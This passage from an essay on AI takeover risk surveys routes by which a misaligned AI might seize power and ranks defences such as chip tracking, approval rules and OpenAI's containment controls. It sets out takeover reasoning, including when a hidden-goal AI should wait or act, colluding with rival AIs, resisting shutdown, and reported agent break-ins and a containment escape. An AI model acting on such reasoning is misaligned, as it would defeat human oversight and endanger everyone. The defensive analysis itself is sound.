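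The project might gain a decisive advantage if it made a large share of the discoveries itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably still do so. Secrets might also be easier to keep than they were in the Industrial Revolution, when whole economies used the new machines and spies had decades to copy them.

#### Open-weight models

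Competitors currently catch up quickly. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so these models show which capabilities are available to people outside the leading companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

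The gap has been similar for some time. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, and that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Epoch AI, which uses its own capability index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

Under Kokotajlo's original scaling, a three-month lead would be decisive only if progress were about 120 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Private models would also matter most in a sudden takeover, because a misaligned AI could act before its developer released it.

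A capability is replicable if rivals can match it within months. Rivals still need hardware to use it, so the faster models spread, the more an AI's advantage would depend on resources that take longer to copy, including chips and the factories that make them.

### Patient accumulation

An AI that expects to get stronger can let people build what it needs. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, the fictional company OpenBrain develops Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that is secretly misaligned. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain and the US government fear falling behind China, so they keep using these systems.

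Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser, and both countries build huge numbers of robots. American and Chinese AIs then negotiate an apparent peace treaty that is really an agreement to share power between themselves. The AIs wait until the robots can run the economy before moving openly against humans, then kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

In this story, people get past most of the barriers for the AI. They build the chip plants, supply the electricity and teach robots to do skilled work, because each of these things is profitable or seems necessary for defence. Time compression diseconomies barely matter to an AI that is in no hurry. Laws against AIs owning property barely matter either, because companies and governments own everything until the AI takes over.

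The AI's main difficulties are staying undiscovered and surviving replacement. Suppose a company replaces its best model every six months, and each new model has an 80% chance of having the same hidden goals as the last. After five years, or ten replacements, the chance that those goals have survived is only about 11%. If the AI helps train its successors and raises the chance at each replacement to 95%, that figure rises to about 60%. In the earlier example, waiting was the better choice if q was more than one in three, so an AI with the 11% chance should act now and one with the 60% chance should wait.

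In the scenario's "slowdown" ending, the company stops Agent-4's copies from sharing a memory, brings in outside researchers, discovers the deception, and shuts Agent-4 down. Both endings start with much the same factories and robots. They turn out differently because people in the slowdown ending decided to investigate and could still switch the AI off.

*AI 2027* suggests a weakness in the argument from barriers. If a resource takes ten years to build, an AI that looks useful for those ten years can gain it without building it itself. *AI 2027* is a story, though, so it can't show how likely any of this is.

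### Seizure from inside a company or state

An AI might begin inside an organisation that already has the resources a takeover would need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about people who could use AI to seize power. For instance, a head of state might push for military AI systems that put the leader's commands first, or a small group might control robots that had replaced human soldiers. A misaligned AI could use the same opportunities, either by advising the leader or by controlling the systems directly.

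A misaligned AI acting through a state or a leading AI company doesn't face the barriers to getting money, chips and legal standing. A state already has an army, taxes and the authority to give orders, and a leading AI company has data centres and billions of dollars. The AI still needs people inside the organisation to obey orders.

Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The order gets through about 36% of the time. If software that always obeys replaces 15 of them, it gets through about 77% of the time. In reality one refusal often encourages others, so removing the people most likely to be the first to refuse could have a larger effect than this calculation shows.

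Strikes and civil disobedience would also be less effective. Forethought points out that a government could replace strikers with AI workers, though only in jobs that AI could already do.

A company has no army, while a state may not understand the AI it depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* argues that the leading laboratories understand the technology better than their regulators do, and that there is no stable balance of power between the two.

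Kokotajlo thinks a company that wanted to rule the United States could gain control of the government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism made more effective by AI, along with some underhand methods. Small groups have often gained control of larger organisations by similar means. He usually imagines that the company's own AIs have already taken it over, in which case controlling the government would give them an army they could never have raised themselves.

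Other countries would still be a barrier to an AI that controlled one government, because they might have their own nuclear weapons, chips and AI systems. Seizing the United States or China would therefore leave the AI far from controlling the world, but in a much stronger position in the race against a coalition. Foreign governments might not realise that anything had changed.

### Gradual disempowerment

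People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to keep them running.

The second reason is that businesses and governments have always depended on people, which makes the dependence easy to overlook. Wages have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, so most people have had money to spend, and businesses have produced what those people want. Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. If AI did most of this work, a government could get its taxes from AI companies' profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

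Competition would encourage people to hand over these roles, as in MIRI's example of the two investment firms. Employers pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers but face few similar costs for AI. Expectations can also speed up the handover. A student who thinks AI will soon do accountants' work has less reason to become an accountant, and an employer who then can't find an accountant has more reason to use AI.

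Kulveit and colleagues think politics might not correct this, because the changes reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against limits on automation. AI could also shape the news and entertainment that people use to form their opinions about AI.

#### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people receive $90 of every $100 an economy produces. If the economy then grows tenfold but their share falls to 20%, they receive $200, more than twice as much as before, while AI systems or their owners direct the other $800.

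If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy until necessities cost three times as much, people's $200 would buy about a quarter less food and housing than their $90 did, even though economic statistics would look healthy throughout.

The barriers to copying resources don't limit AI in this scenario, because nobody needs to copy or seize anything. Carlsmith's incentives don't apply either, since no AI has to decide that a takeover is worth the risk. The process can go only as fast as people are willing to delegate and companies can install AI. Some barriers would eventually hinder humans, because they would have to rebuild skills and institutions they had let decay.

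In a gradual takeover, an opposing coalition might never form. People could unite against Napoleon because they knew who he was, but this threat would come from millions of separate decisions, most of which seem sensible to whoever makes them. However, people would have much more time to notice and respond than in a sudden seizure.

One reply is that people could live on shares and pensions, as retired people already do. AIs might support the laws that protect this income, because they would also want secure property and might worry about what newer AIs would do to them if those laws weakened. If AI systems follow their owners' instructions, the owners also keep their power, and the people who own little lose the most. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep some income through ownership or redistribution, but doubt that aligning each AI with its developer's intentions would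 be enough to prevent disempowerment.

### Rival AIs

All four scenarios would change if several AIs were about equally powerful. One AI might expose another's plot, or they might plot together. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes *AI 2027* so that two other companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. One reader, commenting on the project's blog, highlights the pressure on the story's misaligned AIs to cooperate.

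Carlsmith gives two reasons why AIs might coordinate. They could have the same goals, which is most likely if they are copies of one model, or they could make a deal that each expects to benefit from. AIs might also go rogue separately. For example, if one company's AI went rogue and a government asked another company's AI to help stop it, the second AI might use the opportunity to escape too.

A deal may have few parties. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo describes a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of their best one to three AIs. That would leave about ten "minds" making almost all the important decisions. Ten parties can negotiate more easily than 200 governments.

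Sharing the gains could still make a plot unattractive. Suppose ten AIs would each get a tenth of the power a single winner would have. If that share is worth 0.1 to each AI and cooperating with humans is worth 0.3, none should join, even if success is certain. But an AI with modest goals might get most of what it wants from a tenth of the world's resources. If that share is worth 0.9 to it, it should join whenever the chance of success is above one in three.

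An AI might also do better by informing on the others. Humans could offer it a reward and use contracts and courts to make the promise believable, while AIs planning to break the law would have trouble trusting one another. If each of ten AIs had an independent 10% chance of informing, the plot would have a 35% chance of staying secret.

Companies use similar data and training methods, so their AIs might develop similar hidden goals. If all ten made the same choice for the same reasons, the plot would stay secret 90% of the time. Carlsmith thinks alignment is more likely to differ between companies that use notably different methods.

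Humans might also fail to use an informer. They might refuse to offer it enough, or be unable to tell which of two AIs was lying when each accused the other. Clear evidence, such as a record of an AI trying to copy its own weights, would help, but a capable AI would look for a plot that would leave no such evidence.

Rivalry is therefore most useful while people can still check what the AIs tell them and have something to offer in return. If people have already handed over their factories and armies, they may have little left to offer.

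## Which barriers to defend, and how

People can't defend every barrier, and some defences would achieve nothing. A government could spend billions protecting a chip plant's secrets while a misaligned AI rented that plant's chips over the internet from a cloud provider. Planners need a way to decide which barriers are worth the money.

### Ranking barriers by the delay they buy

The method below comes from neither the strategy literature nor the AI literature, although it uses both.

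1. List the levers a takeover would need, and the routes by which an AI could get each one.
2. Estimate how long each route would take, using evidence of where extra money stopped buying extra speed.
3. Check how much of each lever its owners have already handed to AI, because this shortens the route through the owner.
4. Work out how much time each defence adds, and divide by its cost.

A misaligned AI would presumably take the fastest route open to it, so a defence helps only if it changes the fastest time:

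delay bought = fastest time with the defence − fastest time without it

This formula can give surprising results when there are several routes.

### An example: cloud computing capacity

Suppose a misaligned AI wants to use 10,000 H100 chips for a year. Renting them at the prices Palisade reported would cost about $220 million to $350 million. The times and defence costs below are invented.

| Route | Time now | Possible defence | Time with it | Yearly cost |
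|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert chips inside its developer's data centre | 1 month | Tighter permissions and monitoring | 12 months | $100 million |
| Rent chips through a front company | 3 months | Identity checks | 9 months | $150 million |
| Break into other customers' accounts | 6 months | Better account security | 10 months | $50 million |
| Build a data centre | 36 months | None | 36 months | None |

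Identity checks alone would buy no delay at all, because the AI would still get its chips from its developer in a month. The value of each defence depends on which others are in place:

| Defences | Fastest route | Delay bought | Delay per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks only | 1 month | None | None |
| Permissions only | 3 months | 2 months | 2.0 months |
| Permissions and account security | 3 months | 2 months | 1.3 months |
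| Permissions and identity checks | 6 months | 5 months | 2.0 months |
| All three | 9 months | 8 months | 2.7 months |

Funding all three defences is the best value, although two of them would be worthless alone. A planner who judged each defence separately would fund only the first. Building a data centre is the slowest route and doesn't affect the ranking, so making data centres even harder to build would waste money here.

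The extra months also give people more time to notice the AI's plan. If they have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, their chance of catching the AI rises from 10% if it needs one month to 61% if it needs nine. The delay helps much less if the AI does nothing suspicious while it waits.

The third step, checking for delegation, could overturn the ranking. If the cloud provider lets an AI agent approve new customers, and that agent is misaligned or easily fooled, renting might again take three months, however much the provider spends on identity checks.

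Planners could replace some of these guesses with tests. For example, a provider could hire investigators to try to rent 10,000 chips under a false name and see how far they got.

### The main defences

#### Identity checks by cloud providers

Identity checks make it harder to rent chips anonymously, and they give the police a name if something goes wrong. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. The proposal stalled after the change of government in 2025. It would not have covered American customers, so an AI that paid an American to open an account would have avoided it.

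Experience with other businesses suggests that such checks often fail. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the international rules more often than firms in rich countries.

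Providers would probably check only large orders, since checking everyone who rents one chip for an afternoon would be expensive. But if the threshold were 1,000 chips, an AI could spread 20 orders of 500 chips each across several providers. The providers would have to compare their records to notice this, which raises privacy problems.

#### Chip tracking and location verification

Chip tracking tells a government where chips are, which would help it find a hidden data centre. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

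maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer without stealing the key the chip uses to sign its replies.

In late 2025, Nvidia built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would require location checks on export-controlled chips. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it is one of three chip bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass.

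There is good evidence that smugglers get around export rules when chips aren't tracked. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. There is much less evidence of how well location checks would work against determined smugglers. The checks also don't show who is using a chip, so they wouldn't help against an AI that had rented chips in a registered data centre.

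Chips are still easier to control than published models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, so export controls have to work at other chokepoints. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a global "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They suggest that controls on specialised chips could help enforce a halt, but how governments would monitor the chips is one of about 400 questions they list as still needing research.

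#### Approval by several people

Requiring several people to approve an action protects assets that one person could otherwise give away, such as a model's weights or a large sum of money. Anthropic and OpenAI already require two people to approve access to weights. California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, but doesn't require two approvals.

If each approver has a 20% chance of missing a bad request, and their mistakes are independent, three approvers will all miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if they all rely on the same misleading summary, and it fools everyone half the time, the failure rate is about 50%.

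Requiring more people to approve an AI's request helps most when the approvers have separate sources of information, and at least one of those sources shouldn't depend on that AI. In 2020, three people at Citibank or its contractor approved a payment that should have sent $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent almost $900 million because all three had misunderstood the same software settings. In 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after several employees approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer.

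#### Limits on agents' permissions

Giving each AI agent only the access it needs for its task limits what it can do if it turns out to be misaligned. An agent that sorts invoices, for example, doesn't need to be able to pay them. These limits are mostly a matter of company policy, and in the AI break-ins of summer 2026, agents got past limits that companies had set. In METR's spring investigation, however, access controls did hold agents back.

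The main drawback of requiring human approval is the attention it takes. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check, that is nearly a full-time job. People will be tempted to approve requests without reading them or to give the agent wider permissions. It is probably better to let the agent do harmless things freely and require approval only for actions that would be expensive or hard to undo.

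#### Running essential services by hand

If people can run a service without AI, they can switch the AI off. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, which restored power within six hours. This is unusually good evidence for manual fallback, although the attackers were human and the outage was fairly small.

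Grid operators in North America must have a plan for losing their main control centre and test it every year. The plan is usually to move to another centre with similar computers, which wouldn't help much if the same misaligned AI were running both.

Practising a skill can take little effort compared with rebuilding it. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars in 2015, nearly 20 years after stopping, partly for fear that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. This was possible because books and experienced navigators were still available. A hospital or utility that lost its last experienced staff might find it much harder to restore their skills.

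### OpenAI's containment rules

OpenAI changed its safety practices several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, it paused some training of its most advanced models until it could meet its standards for alignment, security and monitoring, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI paused training again after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment in September and a mechanism for stopping it failed.

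OpenAI published a fuller set of rules on November 18. *Managing frontier AI risk* calls for containing models during research, testing and monitoring them when staff use them, and guarding against misuse after release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and the system automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

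OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research models while they run. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the models if it goes down, so an AI couldn't escape control just by crashing it.

The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, staff have 30 minutes to show that an alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI stops the process. An AI thinking at 50 times human speed could do 25 hours of human thinking in those 30 minutes, but less than half an hour of it in 35 seconds. Faster decisions would therefore reduce the risk much more than a faster switch.

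Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, so it couldn't stop a copy that had already reached someone else's computer. In the cloud example, it mainly defends the route through the developer. That may be the best place to start, but the more easily the AI could rent or steal chips elsewhere, the less this defense would delay it.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain advanced training runs. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls safety cases a goal to work towards, and accepts that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be hard.

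Much of this remains voluntary. OpenAI had already promised to halt development of any model that reached its "Critical" level of risk until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that this promise isn't a legal requirement, although European Union law requires leading AI companies to adopt such a policy.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests that US law should require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI, and let governments and industry manage the overall pace of development. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits.

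The proposed speed limit would bar developers from using a much more capable model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. This would give people longer to look for hidden goals before the model could pass them on to its successor. Developers couldn't shorten the wait by spending more money. Unlike the limit on how fast grass grows, though, this one depends on companies obeying the law.

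Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It has used the time to move staff to security work and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those repairs may matter more than the delay because they will outlast it.

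In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If an AI that nobody could stop is six model generations away, six waits would delay it by only 84 days. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so even if its competitors won't.

Even 84 days is an overestimate, as Häggström acknowledges, because research would continue during each wait. Suppose a company works *a* times as fast with its old model as it would without AI, and *b* times as fast with the new one. A wait of W days then delays it by:

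W × (1 − a/b)

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so let *a* be 2. If *b* is 2.5, the company loses less than three days of progress from a 14-day wait and 18 days from a 90-day wait. If *b* is 10, it loses about 11 and 72 days. The wait therefore slows progress most when a new model is much better than the last, which is also when people most need the time.

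### The US access framework

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine leading AI models for up to 30 days before release. The framework gave the government no power to approve or block a model, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Within days, the government nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

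In August, the White House finalised a framework of voluntary tests for AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The tests are relevant to whether an AI could break into data centres, but provide little evidence about whether it would try to, or whether it could win over officials or run a company.

How well the framework works is hard to judge because the government has kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House still hadn't published it. A non-profit sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026),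 in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether companies may also share those models with foreign governments.

Early access could be a useful defence if officials had the expertise to find problems and the authority to act on them. But a company can withhold a model from a voluntary scheme, and the model may have been running inside the company for months before the 30 days begin.

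### Signs that a barrier is eroding

A barrier can weaken for years without visible trouble. Suppose 100 employees know how to run a service by hand, the service needs 40 of them in an emergency, and 15% of those remaining leave each year without being replaced. After five years 44 remain, which is still enough, but a year later there are only 38. Managers who waited for a failed emergency drill would have little time to train anyone, so they should track the number of qualified people from the start.

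Unattended factories are another sign, but how long they run alone matters more than how many there are. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to make other robots for more than 20 years, and they can reportedly work unsupervised for up to 30 days, though people still supply the parts and repair the machines. It would be more worrying if chip plants and power stations began to run for months without human repairs, because AI's dependence on workers would then provide much less protection.

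AI agents with signing authority also deserve attention. An agent that can only order $200 of coffee poses little danger, but one that can lease a data centre, hire staff or give signing authority to other agents can acquire resources useful for a takeover without human approval. Regulators could ask companies to report the largest commitment an agent can make alone and how quickly a human can cancel it.

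People can also keep formal authority after they have stopped checking anything. In 2015, undercover investigators got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Companies could test human approvers in the same way, by occasionally sending them requests they ought to refuse. If the approvers stop refusing these requests, the approval step no longer provides much protection.

### Costs and objections

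Defences can delay useful work too. A wait that slows a dangerous model could also slow research on a new medicine, and staff who practise running a hospital by hand have less time for patients. eWeek reports that OpenAI's new rules add substantial overhead. This is why the ranking divides delay by cost, which should include what society loses as well as what the defender spends.

#### Rivals who don't follow

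A company that slows down alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Countries face the same problem, and so does a coalition racing against an AI, since its slowest member may hold up the others.

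But some measures barely slow a company down in a race. If a 14-day wait sets a company back by only three days, fear of competitors is a weak reason to refuse it. That fear is a better reason to refuse a long wait when the new model would speed up research tenfold. Competition also weakens identity checks, because customers can move to a provider that doesn't require them. The checks would be more effective if they applied wherever the chips were, which is one argument for combining them with chip tracking.

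#### Owners who gain too much power

A chokepoint that can stop a misaligned AI also gives power to whoever controls the chokepoint. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's order relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids ordinary rule-making and accountability. A president could use control over AI companies to punish critics or reward friends, and a misaligned AI advising that president could exploit that control too.

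Leaving the decision to companies also has problems. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that suits the leading company might protect its profits as well as the public.

Barnett and Scher prefer international control, partly because they think a US national project would carry a high risk of locking in a bad regime. They still rate that risk as medium under their own plan. Splitting authority would reduce the risk, for example by having one body order a halt, another carry it out and a court review it soon afterwards. But each extra step takes time, and if a court took a week to approve an emergency order, it would be too late to stop an AI that could take over in two days.

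#### Single points of failure

Central controls are convenient, but a fault in one can affect every system it controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. A central off switch for AI could cause more harm if hospitals and power grids depended on the systems it stopped. Nvidia has opposed putting kill switches in chips, partly because hackers could exploit them. A misaligned AI could also exploit them to disable the AI systems people were using against it.

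OpenAI's decision to stop its models whenever Control Room fails is sensible for research, where a false alarm mainly means lost work. The same design would be dangerous for an AI running a ventilator, unless staff could take over immediately. Manual fallback therefore makes other defences more useful, because people can safely switch off an AI when they suspect something is wrong instead of waiting until they are sure.

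#### Barriers that would protect the AI

Some barriers to takeover would protect an AI that got past them. Thick walls, armed guards and private generators make a data centre hard for an AI to seize, but they would also make it hard for people to take back from one. A chip plant that takes five years to copy would be a strong defence while humans ran it, but if an AI took it over, people would need five years to build another.

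Planners should therefore ask how a defence would work if the asset changed hands. Defences that need people to keep renewing their consent look better on this test. For example, engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless they receive a new digital licence every few weeks. If an AI seized a data centre full of such chips, its owners could let the licences expire. This would work only while people controlled the keys used to issue licences and the AI couldn't alter the chips. It would also create another single point of failure. A power line that people can disconnect from outside the site is a simpler defence of this kind, but on-site generators would make it less effective.
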